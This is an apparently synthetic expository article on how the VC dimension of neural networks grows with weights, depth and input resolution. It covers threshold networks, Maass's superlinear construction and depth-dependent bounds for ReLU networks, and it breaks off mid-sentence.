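# How the VC dimension of neural networks grows with weights, depth and input resolution

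## What the VC dimension counts

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a class of classifiers is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it around 1970 as a measure of how flexible a class is, and learning theorists use it to work out how many examples a learner needs. A neural network with fixed wiring defines such a class, made up of the classifiers given by every possible setting of its weights.

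The VC dimension of a network depends on its number of weights, the function each unit applies, the number of layers, and sometimes the resolution of its inputs. When units output only 0 or 1, adding layers without adding weights increases the VC dimension by essentially nothing. When units apply the piecewise linear function max(0, x), the VC dimension can grow roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers.

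### Networks and their symbols

A feedforward network is a directed graph without cycles. *Neural Networks with Quadratic VC Dimension*, by Koiran and Sontag, defines nodes without incoming edges as inputs and all other nodes as computation units. A unit multiplies each value it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function (the activation) to the sum. A unit with k incoming edges therefore has k + 1 adjustable numbers.

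A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total x is at least zero and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, x), and a sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If a network's last unit outputs a real number, the sign of that number is the label.

The right-hand column below describes a small network with two inputs, three hidden units each connected to both inputs, and one output unit connected to all three hidden units.

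| Symbol | Meaning | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| W | weights and biases in the whole network | 3·3 + 4 = 13 |
| L | layers: edges on the longest path from an input to the output | 2 |
| U | computation units | 4 |
| n | coordinates of one input | 2 |
| F | largest number of inputs to one first-layer unit (fan-in) | 2 |
| m | input points under consideration | any |
| D | resolution: each coordinate is an integer from −D to D | set by the data |

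F and n differ when a unit receives only part of the input. If the first-layer units take 3-by-3 patches of a 28-by-28 image, n is 784 and F is 9. Bartlett and Williamson used the grid {−D, …, D}^n as the input domain for sigmoid networks in *The VC Dimension and Pseudodimension of Two-Layer Neural Networks with Discrete Inputs*. A larger D allows finer inputs. Black-and-white pixels fit into D = 1, while 8-bit grey values, shifted to centre on zero, need D = 128.

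### Shattering

A class shatters a set of m inputs if it produces all 2^m labellings of them with 0 and 1. The class's growth function, Π(m), is the largest number of different labellings it produces on any m inputs. The VC dimension is the largest m for which Π(m) = 2^m, or infinity if there is no largest one.

A single threshold unit with two inputs divides the plane with a straight line and gives label 1 to one side and 0 to the other. The points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) can be labelled in eight ways, and some line produces each labelling. No set of four points has this property. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from the corners, because a side that contains all three corners contains the whole triangle. If the four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, no line separates the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other,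 because the crossing point would have to lie on both sides. If three of the points are collinear, no line separates the middle one from the outer two. The VC dimension of the unit is therefore 3.

The same argument works in n dimensions, where Maass, in *Perspectives of Current Research about the Complexity of Learning on Neural Nets*, gives the VC dimension of one threshold unit as n + 1. It is at least n + 1 because the unit can produce every labelling of the origin and the n unit vectors. The bias is 0 if the origin should get label 1 and −1 otherwise, and the weight of each coordinate is 1 if its unit vector should get label 1 and −1 otherwise. It is at most n + 1 because, by Radon's theorem, any n + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, and no hyperplane separates such groups. The shattered points have only 0 and 1 as coordinates, so finer input resolution does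 not increase the VC dimension of a single threshold unit.

Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a lower bound on the VC dimension needs only one shattered set, whereas an upper bound has to rule out every set of the next size. For example, lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, even though they can produce only six of the eight labellings of three collinear points, because no line separates the middle point from the other two. Proofs of lower bounds for networks therefore usually construct a set of inputs and give a recipe for choosing the weights that produce each labelling. Proofs of upper bounds usually count labellings.

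The VC dimension of one threshold unit equals its number of weights, but this equality does not hold in general. Zhao's counterexample is the class that gives x the label 1 when sin(ax) > 0. It has a single parameter, a, and infinite VC dimension. On the two points 0.1 and 0.01, the values a = π, 11π, 101π and 111π produce the labellings (1,1), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0). Adding digits to the multiple of π gives every possible labelling of further points at 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. Any upper bound in terms of the number of weights W must therefore use some property of the activation function.

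The pseudodimension of a class of real-valued functions is the largest m for which there are m inputs, each with its own threshold, such that functions in the class lie above and below these thresholds in all 2^m combinations. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) note in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the pseudodimension equals the VC dimension for the functions computed by a network with fixed wiring and fixed activations, so a bound on either applies to both.

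### Why the number of examples follows it

The standard setting is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives independent random examples labeled by an unknown classifier in the class. With probability at least 1 − η, it must return a classifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. This must hold for every input distribution and every classifier in the class that could supply the labels.

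Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that the number of examples necessary and sufficient for this is of order (v + log(1/η))/ε, where v is the VC dimension. His learner takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. A learner that returns any classifier in the class that fits all the examples can need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the term with v. If there may be no classifier in the class that fits the labels, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best one's error, then ε² replaces ε in the denominator, according to the survey of known results in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026).

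*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses a distribution that shows why learning takes many examples when the shattered set is large. It puts probability 1 − 4ε on one of v shattered points and spreads the remaining 4ε evenly over the other v − 1. Every labelling of these rare points is possible, so the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the rest. A learner that has seen half of the rare points can only guess on the other half, and it guesses wrong half the time, so its average error is ½ · ½ · 4ε = ε. To get the error down to ε, it therefore has to see about half of the rare points, and since an example lands on one with probability only 4ε, this takes at least about (v − 1)/(8ε) examples. The rigorous bound that Hanneke quotes is (v − 1)/(32ε), for ε up to 1/8 and η up to 1/100.

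In the other direction, a small VC dimension limits how far the error rate on a sample is likely to be from the true error rate. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the usual proof, which compares the N training examples with an imaginary second sample of the same size. For any one labelling of the 2N points, the chance that the two halves show very different error rates falls exponentially with N. The class produces at most Π(2N) labellings of these points. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension v produces at most (eN/v)^v labellings of N > v points. This bound grows only polynomially in N, so the exponential fall outweighs it once N is large enough compared with v. For lines in the plane, the unsimplified form of the lemma allows at most 166,751 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points.

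VC bounds hold for every data distribution, including the worst case. Zhao stresses that many networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on natural data, which these bounds cannot explain.

### Counting sign patterns

A network has infinitely many weight settings, so we can't count them all. But settings that give the same labels on the m inputs are equivalent on those inputs, so we hold the inputs fixed and treat the weights as the variables.

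A threshold unit with two inputs and no bias has decision lines that all pass through the origin. Each input point x divides the plane of weight vectors along the line w·x = 0. Weights on one side label x as 1, and weights on the other side label it as 0. Two points can divide the plane into four sectors, one for each possible labelling, and m points give at most 2m sectors. Three points therefore give at most six of the eight possible labellings, so the VC dimension is 2.

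Labels may also depend nonlinearly on the weights. Suppose there is only one weight, and the label of each input is the sign of a quadratic polynomial in that weight. Each quadratic has at most two roots, and its sign changes only there. Three inputs give at most six roots, and hence at most seven sign patterns as the weight runs along the real line. Shattering three points requires all eight patterns, so the class cannot do it.

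The sign-pattern lemma extends this to any number of weights:

> Let p₁, …, p_m be polynomials of degree at most d in W real variables, with W ≤ m. As the variables range over all real values, the signs of the polynomials (positive or not) form at most 2(2emd/W)^W different patterns.

Here e is 2.718…. The lemma goes back to a 1968 theorem of Hugh Warren, who counted only patterns in which no polynomial is zero. Bartlett and colleagues use the form given here. Its main point, as *Coin Flipping in Dynamic Programming is Almost Useless* (2020) explains, is that the number of variables is what matters once there are more polynomials than variables. W is in the exponent, while m and d appear only in the base. The theorem remains a standard tool, and *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) uses it as the only outside algebraic result in the capacity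 part of its lower-bound proof.

The lemma gives a loose upper bound. For lines through the origin, where W = 2 and d = 1, the bound compares with the true count as follows.

| Inputs m | Most sectors, 2m | Lemma, 2(em)² | All labellings, 2^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 133 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,478 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 22 | 1,788 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 40 | 5,911 | 1,048,576 |

The bound first drops below 2^m at m = 11, so the lemma alone proves only that the VC dimension is at most 10, while the actual value is 2. This method tends to give the correct growth rate but inaccurate constants.

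### From a count to a bound

Suppose that the label of every input is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d in the W weights. The count turns into a bound on the VC dimension like this:

1. Let the class shatter m inputs. If m is smaller than W there is nothing to prove, so assume m ≥ W.
2. All 2^m labellings occur, and each is a sign pattern of m polynomials, one per input. Hence 2^m ≤ 2(2emd/W)^W.
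3. Take logarithms to base 2: m ≤ 1 + W log₂(2ed · m/W).
4. The unknown m is still on the right, but only inside a logarithm, and only as the ratio m/W. A short calculation by Bartlett and colleagues removes it. For d ≥ 3 the result is m ≤ 1 + W log₂(4ed log₂(2ed)).

So m is at most of order W log d. With 100 weights, the bound is about 705 for degree 3, 1,330 for degree 100 and 1,705 for degree 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the degree.

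The output of a network with several layers is usually not a single polynomial in its weights. A ReLU unit, for instance, switches between two formulas depending on the weights and the input. If the signs of s polynomials per input determine the label, then ms replaces m in the lemma, and the VC bound becomes of order W log(sd). When s is exponential in the number of units, log s is proportional to that number, so the bound includes a term proportional to W times the number of units.

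### The cap from a finite domain

A class cannot shatter more points than there are possible inputs, so a finite input set bounds the VC dimension. The VC dimension is at most (2D + 1)^n on the grid {−D, …, D}^n, and at most 2^n on Boolean inputs, where each coordinate is 0 or 1. A network with ten Boolean inputs thus has a VC dimension of at most 1,024, even if it has a million weights. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, the bound is about 10^236, which is too large to be useful.

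Without assumptions on the activation function, the VC dimension of a network with n Boolean inputs has no general upper bound smaller than 2^n. Maass reports a construction by Eduardo Sontag of smooth, strictly increasing activation functions with which a network of only two hidden units reaches 2^n.

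## Threshold networks: slightly faster than linear growth, whatever the depth

Whatever its depth, a threshold network with W weights and biases has a VC dimension of at most order W log W, and some networks reach this order. Thomas Cover proved the upper bound in 1968. Eric Baum and David Haussler proved it again in 1989 in the form 2W log₂(eU), where U is the number of units.

### Multiplying the labellings of the units

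Cover had already worked out how much information single threshold units and some low-dimensional networks can store (*Notes on Classification Capacities*, 1965). For general networks, *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 2009) gives Baum and Haussler's proof, which goes through the network one unit at a time.

Fix m inputs, with m at least W. Number the units so that each receives values only from the inputs and lower-numbered units. Unit i has dᵢ weights and biases, and the dᵢ add up to W.

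1. Unit 1 receives the m inputs. Its VC dimension is d₁, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma it labels them in at most (em/d₁)^d₁ ways.
2. Fix one of these labellings. Unit 2 now receives m fixed vectors, made up of input coordinates and possibly the output of unit 1. It labels them in at most (em/d₂)^d₂ ways, whatever the vectors are. The two units together therefore produce at most (em/d₁)^d₁ · (em/d₂)^d₂ patterns.
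3. Continue up to the output unit. The product of all U factors bounds the number of patterns in the whole network, and hence the number of labellings at the output.
4. For given W and U, the product is largest when all units have the same number of parameters, W/U. (Its logarithm is, up to a fixed term, the entropy of the proportions dᵢ/W, and entropy is largest for equal proportions.) So Π(m) ≤ (emU/W)^W.
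5. If the network shatters the m inputs, then 2^m ≤ (emU/W)^W. With t = m/W, this means t ≤ log₂(eUt). For two or more units, the inequality fails for every t above 2 log₂(eU), so the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(eU).

For the small network in the table of symbols, with W = 13 and U = 4, the formula gives 89. Solving the inequality in step 5 directly gives 78.

Cruder counts give almost the same bound. Zhao leaves out the division by dᵢ and gets at most (em)^W labellings, and Maass uses m^(2W) in his survey. Both lead to W log W, while the more careful count gives W log U.

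### Where depth drops out

Depth stops mattering at step 2, because the number of ways a unit can label m vectors depends on m and the unit's own parameters, not on how many layers produced the vectors. A long chain of units and a single wide layer therefore lead to the same product if their units have the same numbers of parameters.

The step works because threshold units can produce only finitely many patterns of outputs on m inputs. If the weights in the early layers change but these outputs don't, the later layers receive the same vectors. Anthony and Bartlett note that the proof does not carry over directly to sigmoid units, since even a single sigmoid unit has infinitely many possible output values.

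Depth can still affect the bound slightly through U, because a deep network may spread its weights over more units. With 10,000 weights and biases, the bound is about 162,000 for 100 units and 228,000 for 1,000 units. Each unit needs at least one weight and a bias, so 10,000 parameters allow at most 5,000 units, which keeps the bound below 275,000.

Extra layers can add much less capacity than this when the network has few input coordinates. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks* that along any straight line through the input space, the output of a threshold network is piecewise constant with at most p + 1 pieces, where p is the number of units in the first hidden layer. Each of these units switches at most once along the line. Later layers receive constant values between switches, so they can't add more switches. A network with a single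 input coordinate therefore shatters at most p + 1 points, because alternating labels on p + 2 points would need p + 2 pieces.

A similar count works for inputs in the plane. If the first hidden layer has 20 units, their 20 lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions, and the later layers can only choose a label for each region. One line can split m points in at most m² − m + 2 ways. Shattering m points therefore requires 2^m ≤ (m² − m + 2)^20 · 2^211, which fails for every m ≥ 578. So a network with two inputs and 99 hidden layers of 20 units has VC dimension at most 577, although it has 41,241 weights and biases and the general bound for it is about a million.

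*VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* (2021) gives a general bound of this kind. In the networks it covers, r linear units combine d inputs, k threshold units act on the results, and an arbitrary Boolean function turns the k bits into a label. The VC dimension is at most of order k^r + dk log k. This bound does not depend on how many weights the network uses to compute the Boolean function.

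Kong and colleagues also show how networks can exceed these limits. They consider networks with L layers of width p, which have about Lp² weights. If skip connections also carry some values directly from earlier layers to later ones, the VC dimension is of order Lp², up to logarithmic factors, even when there are few inputs. If each layer also contains s linear units, which pass on real numbers, the order rises to the larger of Lp² and L²ps. With as many linear units as threshold units, this is L times the number of weights. So depth adds almost nothing in a pure threshold network because each unit passes on only one bit.

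### Linear lower bounds and a plausible conjecture

Threshold networks whose VC dimension is proportional to W are fairly easy to build. Baum built them in 1988 for real inputs in general position, meaning that no n + 1 of the points lie on one hyperplane. Anthony and Bartlett trace the technique to Nilsson's 1965 work.

One such argument uses a network with n inputs, an even number k of hidden units and one output unit. Take nk points in general position and any labelling of them. At most nk/2 points have the rarer label. Divide these into k/2 groups of up to n points, and for each group choose a hyperplane that passes through its points and no others. Assign two hidden units to each hyperplane, with parallel boundaries slightly to either side of it. Both units output 1 in the thin slab between the boundaries, and exactly one of them does so elsewhere. The sum of all hidden outputs is therefore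 at least k/2 + 1 for points with the rarer label and k/2 for the others, so the output unit can separate the two labels with a threshold. With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the network has 241 weights and biases and shatters 200 points.

Bartlett (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*, proved lower bounds linear in the number of weights for arbitrary two-layer threshold networks and some fully connected three-layer ones, all with real inputs. For two layers, a linear lower bound is also possible with binary inputs. Anthony and Bartlett give an example showing why the three-layer result needs a restriction. If the first hidden layer has k₁ units, it has at most 2^k₁ different output patterns, so a second hidden layer with 2^k₁ units is enough for the network to compute every Boolean function of the first layer's outputs. Adding more units to the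 second layer then increases the number of weights but not the VC dimension.

By the early 1990s, the upper bound was of order W log W and the lower bounds were of order W. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, reports that people had frequently conjectured that the true upper bound was of order W. It was hard to imagine that a network's VC dimension could exceed the sum of its units' VC dimensions, which is W because each unit contributes its number of weights and biases. The proof of the upper bound also looks wasteful, since it counts every unit as producing its largest possible number of labellings on the same m inputs.

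For many sets of points the intuition is correct. Kowalczyk considered N points chosen at random in n-dimensional space and multilayer threshold networks with h units in the first hidden layer. With positive probability, the points are such that the number of labellings is exactly

2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, nh)],

where C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from N − 1. A single unit with nh inputs produces equally many labellings of N points in general position. The network can therefore shatter such a set only if it has at most nh + 1 points, about one for each weight in the first layer. Cover's measure of capacity is the number of points at which half of all labellings are available, and by that measure the network stores two points per weight, just as a single unit does. A counterexample to the conjecture needed a special arrangement of points.

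### Storing permutations in the weights

Maass refuted the conjecture with a network of two hidden layers (L = 3). For q a power of two, the network has at most 17q² edges and shatters q² log₂ q points. The construction adapts circuit designs that Neciporuk published in 1964 and Lupanov in 1972.

The points are Boolean vectors made of three blocks, with q, q and log₂ q coordinates. Each has exactly one 1 in each block, at positions a, b and c, so there are q² log₂ q points.

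Any labelling of these points assigns log₂ q labels to each pair (a, b), one for each c. Together these labels are the binary digits of a number g(a, b) between 0 and q − 1. The network has to store the q × q table of these numbers and output digit c of the entry in row a and column b.

A weighted sum can look up a number by its column. If coordinate b of a block is 1 and the others are 0, the weighted sum of the block is the weight at position b. But a weighted sum can't look up an entry in an arbitrary table by row a and column b at once, because it splits into one term that depends on a and another that depends on b. Maass therefore stores the table the other way round.

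Suppose first that each column contains every number from 0 to q − 1 exactly once, so that the column is a permutation. Let w(i, b) be the row in which the number i stands in column b. These row numbers are integers from 1 to q, and they serve as weights. For each i, the first hidden layer has two units:

- One unit outputs 1 if a ≥ w(i, b).
- The other outputs 1 if a ≤ w(i, b).

Both are ordinary threshold units. The weights 1, 2, …, q on the first block produce a, and the weights w(i, 1), …, w(i, q) on the second block produce w(i, b). Both units output 1 if i is the entry in row a and column b, and otherwise exactly one does.

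To read digit c, a unit in the second hidden layer adds up the outputs of the q/2 pairs whose number i has a 1 as digit c. The sum is q/2 + 1 if the entry g(a, b) is one of these numbers, and q/2 if it is not.

For example, let q = 4 and let a column contain the numbers 2, 0, 3, 1 from top to bottom, or 10, 00, 11, 01 in binary. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 are in rows 2, 4, 1 and 3, so those are their weights. The numbers whose first binary digit is 1 are 2 and 3, with weights 1 and 3. For row 3, the pair with weight 1 adds 1 to the sum and the pair with weight 3 adds 2. The sum is 3, which is q/2 + 1, so the first digit is 1. For row 2, each pair adds 1, so the sum is 2 and the first digit is 0.

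Each column can be any of q! permutations, so the q² weights w(i, b) can represent (q!)^q different tables. This comes to about log₂ q − 1.44 bits per weight. For q = 1,024, about 8.6 of the 10 bits in each weight affect which function the network computes. Maass calls these "program-bits".

An arbitrary labelling may repeat numbers within a column. If all labels are 0, for example, every entry is 0. Maass therefore uses four tables in which every column is a permutation. In the first half of the rows, the required entry is the bitwise exclusive-or of the entries in tables 1 and 2, which has a 1 wherever the two binary strings differ. In the second half, it is the exclusive-or of the entries in tables 3 and 4. One can fill tables 1 and 2 row by row. The entry in table 1 must be new to its column, and so must the entry it forces in table 2. Each earlier row rules out at most two of the q choices,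 so at least two remain at row q/2. Beyond that row the choices could run out, so the second half needs its own pair of tables.

A digit of the exclusive-or is 1 if one table has a 1 there and the other has a 0. For each c, four units in the second hidden layer cover the two ways this can happen in each half of the rows. Every sum has only two possible values, so a single threshold unit can check all the conditions at once, including the position of the 1 in the third block. The output unit outputs 1 if any of these 4 log₂ q units does. The wiring is the same for every labelling, and only the weights on 8q² edges change.

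Maass's result also covers ordinary fully connected networks of any fixed depth with at least two hidden layers. It applies when a network has n inputs and a number of units proportional to n, with a fixed fraction of the units in the first hidden layer and at least 4 log₂ n in the second. Such a network has about n² weights and a VC dimension of order n² log n. Setting the unneeded weights to zero leaves a smaller copy of the construction, and any further layers pass its output on.

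### What the extra logarithm depends on

The upper bound holds for real inputs of unlimited resolution, while Maass's points have only 0 and 1 as coordinates. Binary inputs are therefore enough to get the extra logarithm with two or more hidden layers. The weights, however, need more precision as q grows, because the integers from 1 to q take log₂ q bits each, and weights with a fixed number of bits could not store the growing number of labels.

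The resolution of the inputs may matter more in networks with one hidden layer. Maass's survey reports that Akito Sakurai obtained a VC dimension of order W log W for certain networks of this kind with real inputs. The survey lists as an open problem whether every such network with Boolean inputs has a VC dimension of at most order W.

Other constructions also reach W log W. Sakurai shows in *On the VC-Dimension of Depth Four Threshold Circuits* that, for large N and a fixed number of inputs, a depth-four circuit needs between about 2.4 and 4 times √(N/log N) units to label N points in every possible way. Since U units have at most of order U² connections, this again means about W log W points for W weights.

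*VC dimension of partially quantized neural networks in the overparametrized regime* uses a 2019 theorem by Baldi and Vershynin. The theorem shows that two hidden layers of about c · 2^(k/2)/√k threshold units each, where c is a constant, are enough to compute any Boolean function of k inputs. Such a network therefore shatters all 2^k possible inputs, with about c² · 2^k/k weights between its hidden layers. That is about k/c² points per weight, and k is roughly the logarithm of the number of weights.

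### The logarithm at ordinary sizes

Maass counts exactly 16q² + (8 log₂ q + 2)q + 16 log₂ q edges and 8q + 8 log₂ q + 3 units in the construction. The table compares the number of points the construction shatters with the upper bound from step 5 of the proof.

| q | Edges | Shattered points | Points per edge | Upper bound per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68,832 | 24,576 | 0.36 | 14.4 |
| 1,024 | 16,861,344 | 10,485,760 | 0.62 | 18.7 |
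| 65,536 | 6.87 × 10^10 | 6.87 × 10^10 | just under 1 | 25.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.75 × 10^11 | 2.92 × 10^11 | 1.06 | 26.2 |

At q = 1,024, the network shatters about 10.5 million points and has at most 17.8 million edges by the simpler bound of 17q². This is fewer points per parameter than in the slab construction, which has 200 points for 241 parameters and a VC dimension that grows only linearly. The guaranteed number of points per edge first exceeds one near 3 × 10^11 edges. Beyond that it is about (log₂ q)/16, so adding one more point per edge requires multiplying q by 65,536 and the number of edges by about four billion.

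At q = 1,024, the upper bound is about 30 times the number of shattered points, so better constructions may exist. But the bound per weight grows slowly, from 14.4 to 26.2 points as the number of edges grows by a factor of four million. For threshold networks of ordinary size, it is therefore fair to summarize the VC dimension as proportional to the number of weights.

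## ReLU and piecewise polynomial networks: upper bounds that grow with depth

A ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL log W. This bound grows with depth, unlike the bound for threshold networks, which does not depend on depth. A bound of the same order holds for any piecewise linear activation with a fixed number of pieces. For activations with curved pieces, such as the squared ReLU max(0, x)², the best known upper bound has an additional term of order WL², and it is an open question whether networks can reach it.

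### From W² to a bound that includes the number of layers

*Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers* (Goldberg and Jerrum, 1995) studied classifiers whose labels depend on polynomial inequalities. If s inequalities, each of degree at most d in the W weights and the input coordinates, determine an input's label, then counting sign patterns shows that the VC dimension is at most 2W log₂(8eds).

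Goldberg and Jerrum also considered classes in which a program can compute the label in t steps, counting each operation on real numbers as one step. Such a program can branch into at most 2^t paths. Each multiplication at most doubles the degree of a polynomial, so the degree d is at most 2^t. The logarithms of s and d are therefore at most proportional to t, and the VC dimension is at most of order Wt. A network with W weights and simple activations takes a number of steps proportional to W, so its VC dimension is at most of order W².

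Koiran and Sontag built networks that reach this order, but their networks get deeper as W grows. In practice the number of layers is often small and fixed. For this case, Bartlett, Meir and Maiorov, in *Almost Linear VC Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks*, proved a much smaller bound in 1998. If the activation has degree d and p breakpoints (points where one piece ends and the next begins), the VC dimension is at most

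2WL log₂(2eWLpU) + 2WL² log₂(d + 1) + 2L.

For a fixed number of layers, this bound is of order W log W, as for threshold networks. Bartlett and colleagues later removed the L² term for ReLU units in a paper published in final form in 2019.

### Cutting up the space of weights

The output of a ReLU network is not a single polynomial in its weights, so the sign-pattern lemma does not apply to it directly. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit with weight w₁ and no bias, and an output unit with weight w₂ and bias b. On the inputs 1 and −1 it computes the following values.

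| | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ > 0 | w₁w₂ + b | b |
| w₁ < 0 | b | −w₁w₂ + b |

Each row contains only polynomials. The proof extends this to any network by dividing the weight space into regions where, for each input, every unit stays on one piece of its activation as the weights vary.

Fix m inputs. Let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i, and Wᵢ the number of weights and biases in layers 1 to i. A unit's total is the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias, and the unit applies its activation to this total.

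1. In the first layer, each unit's total on a given input is a polynomial of degree 1 in the W₁ first-layer weights. There are mk₁ such totals. By the sign-pattern lemma, their signs form at most 2(2emk₁/W₁)^W₁ patterns. Each pattern defines a region of weight space. Within a region, each unit is either on for a given input and passes on its total, or off and passes on 0.
2. Stay within one of these regions. A second-layer unit multiplies first-layer outputs by its own weights, so its total is a polynomial of degree 2 in the W₂ weights of the first two layers. There are mk₂ such totals, and their signs split the region into at most 2(2em · 2k₂/W₂)^W₂ smaller ones.
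3. Continue through the layers. Each layer multiplies by one more weight, and max(0, x) leaves the degree unchanged, so the totals in layer i have degree i. Each region from the previous layer splits into at most 2(2em · ikᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ parts.
4. In the last layer, the signs of the m outputs are the labels. The number of labellings is therefore at most the product of all L factors:

   Π(m) ≤ ∏ᵢ 2(2em · ikᵢ/Wᵢ)^Wᵢ.

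5. By the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means, the product is at most 2^L · (2emR/ΣWᵢ)^ΣWᵢ, where R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L.
6. If the network shatters the m inputs, this number is at least 2^m. Solving for m in the same way as for a single list of polynomials gives

   m ≤ L + ΣWᵢ · log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)).

R is at most LU, and L is at most U, so the logarithm is of order log U. An activation with p breakpoints requires comparing each total with p numbers instead of one. This replaces R with pR in the final formula, so the bound grows only logarithmically with p.

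The 1998 proof divides the weight space in the same way, but it assumes that the degree can double from each layer to the next, which gives 2^(i−1) in layer i instead of i. The logarithm of 2^(i−1) is i − 1, and adding this up over L layers, with up to W weights each, produces the term of order WL². With the correct degree for ReLU units, the logarithm is only log i, so the WL² term disappears.

### Effective depth

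Depth enters the bound through the exponents Wᵢ. A ReLU unit in layer i receives real numbers that still depend on all the weights in earlier layers, so the count for layer i must treat those weights as variables.

With threshold units, only a layer's own weights matter within a region. If the hidden unit in the small example were a threshold unit, the network's outputs for w₁ > 0 would be w₂ + b and b, without w₁. The exponents for a threshold network therefore add up to W, while those for a ReLU network add up to

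ΣWᵢ = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_L.

Bartlett and colleagues call the ratio L̄ = ΣWᵢ/W the effective depth, so the bound is of order L̄W log U. A first-layer weight belongs to every Wᵢ, so it counts L times in the sum, while a weight of the output unit counts once. L̄ is therefore the average number of layers from a weight's own layer to the output, counting that layer. It is close to 1 if nearly all the weights are near the output, and close to L if nearly all of them are in the first layer. If every layer has the same number of weights, L̄ is (L + 1)/2.

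### A worked network

Consider a network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each, and one output unit.

| Layer | Units kᵢ | Weights and biases | Running total Wᵢ | i · kᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 · 11 = 1,100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 · 101 = 10,100 | 11,200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 · 101 = 10,100 | 21,300 | 300 |
| 4 (output) | 1 | 101 | 21,401 | 4 |
| Sum | 301 | W = 21,401 | ΣWᵢ = 55,001 | R = 604 |

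The effective depth is 55,001/21,401, or about 2.57. The logarithm in step 6 is about 16.2, so the VC dimension is at most about 892,500, or 42 points per weight. Solving the inequality from step 4 numerically, without merging the factors, lowers the bound to about 742,000, or 35 points per weight.

The 1998 formula gives about 5.3 million for the same network, while W² is about 458 million before multiplying by any constant. The later proofs thus made the bound several hundred times smaller for a network of ordinary size.

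The next table compares networks with 10 inputs and about 21,000 weights each. Its last column gives the bound 2W log₂(eU) for threshold units with the same wiring.

| Hidden layers | L | L̄ | ReLU bound | ReLU bound per weight | Threshold bound per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,783 units | 2 | 1.92 | 737,000 | 34 | 24 |
| 3 of 100 units | 4 | 2.57 | 893,000 | 42 | 19 |
| 9 of 50 units | 10 | 5.61 | 2,161,000 | 103 | 21 |
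| 99 of 14 units | 100 | 50.83 | 25,035,000 | 1,207 | 24 |

The bound per weight stays between 19 and 24 for threshold units, but for ReLU units it grows by a factor of about 35 from the shallowest network to the deepest. Most of this growth comes from the effective depth, which increases by a factor of about 27, and the rest comes from the logarithm.

These upper bounds alone do not prove that the deep network shatters more points. But Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks with a VC dimension of order WL log(W/L). Unless L is nearly as large as W, this matches the upper bound up to a constant factor, so with the best choice of wiring, the VC dimension does grow with depth.

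### Why weights near the input count for more

Two networks with the same numbers of layers and units can have quite different effective depths. The networks in the following table all have three hidden layers and one output unit.

| Inputs | Hidden units per layer | W | L̄ | Bound | Bound per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 50, 300 | 16,261 | 2.03 | 563,000 | 35 |
| 10 | 100, 100, 100 | 21,401 | 2.57 | 893,000 | 42 |
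| 10 | 300, 50, 10 | 18,871 | 3.15 | 932,000 | 49 |
| 784 | 100, 100, 100 | 98,801 | 3.69 | 5,916,000 | 60 |

The first and third networks have the same hidden layers in opposite order. In the third, most of the weights are in the first two layers, and the bound per weight is about 40% higher. The fourth network takes the pixels of a 28-by-28 image as its inputs. Almost 80% of its weights are in the first layer, so its effective depth is close to the full four layers. Higher image resolution therefore increases this bound in two ways, by adding weights and by adding them where they count most. (This applies to networks in which each first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel.)

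A weight in the last layer counts only once. If all earlier weights are fixed, the output unit is an ordinary threshold unit with fixed inputs, so it can shatter at most one point per weight and bias. A weight in the first layer, however, affects the weighted sums in all later layers, and units in each of those layers can turn on or off at different values of the weight. A small change in the weight can therefore switch an input's label many times.

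Bartlett and colleagues say only that the upper bound suggests early weights contribute more. The bound alone can't establish this, because the proof might overestimate how much those weights contribute. The lower-bound construction by Bartlett and colleagues supports the idea, because it places most of its weights near the input, as does the 1998 construction.

### A bound in terms of the number of units

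A second bound from the same paper depends on the number of units, U, instead of the number of layers. For piecewise polynomial activations of fixed degree with a fixed number of pieces, the VC dimension is at most of order WU. The proof applies the theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum to a list of inequalities that determines which units are on.

A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and no biases shows how to build the list. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights into the hidden units, and w₃ and w₄ the weights from them to the output. Two inequalities, w₁x > 0 and w₂x > 0, determine which hidden units are on. The label then depends on the sign of one further polynomial:

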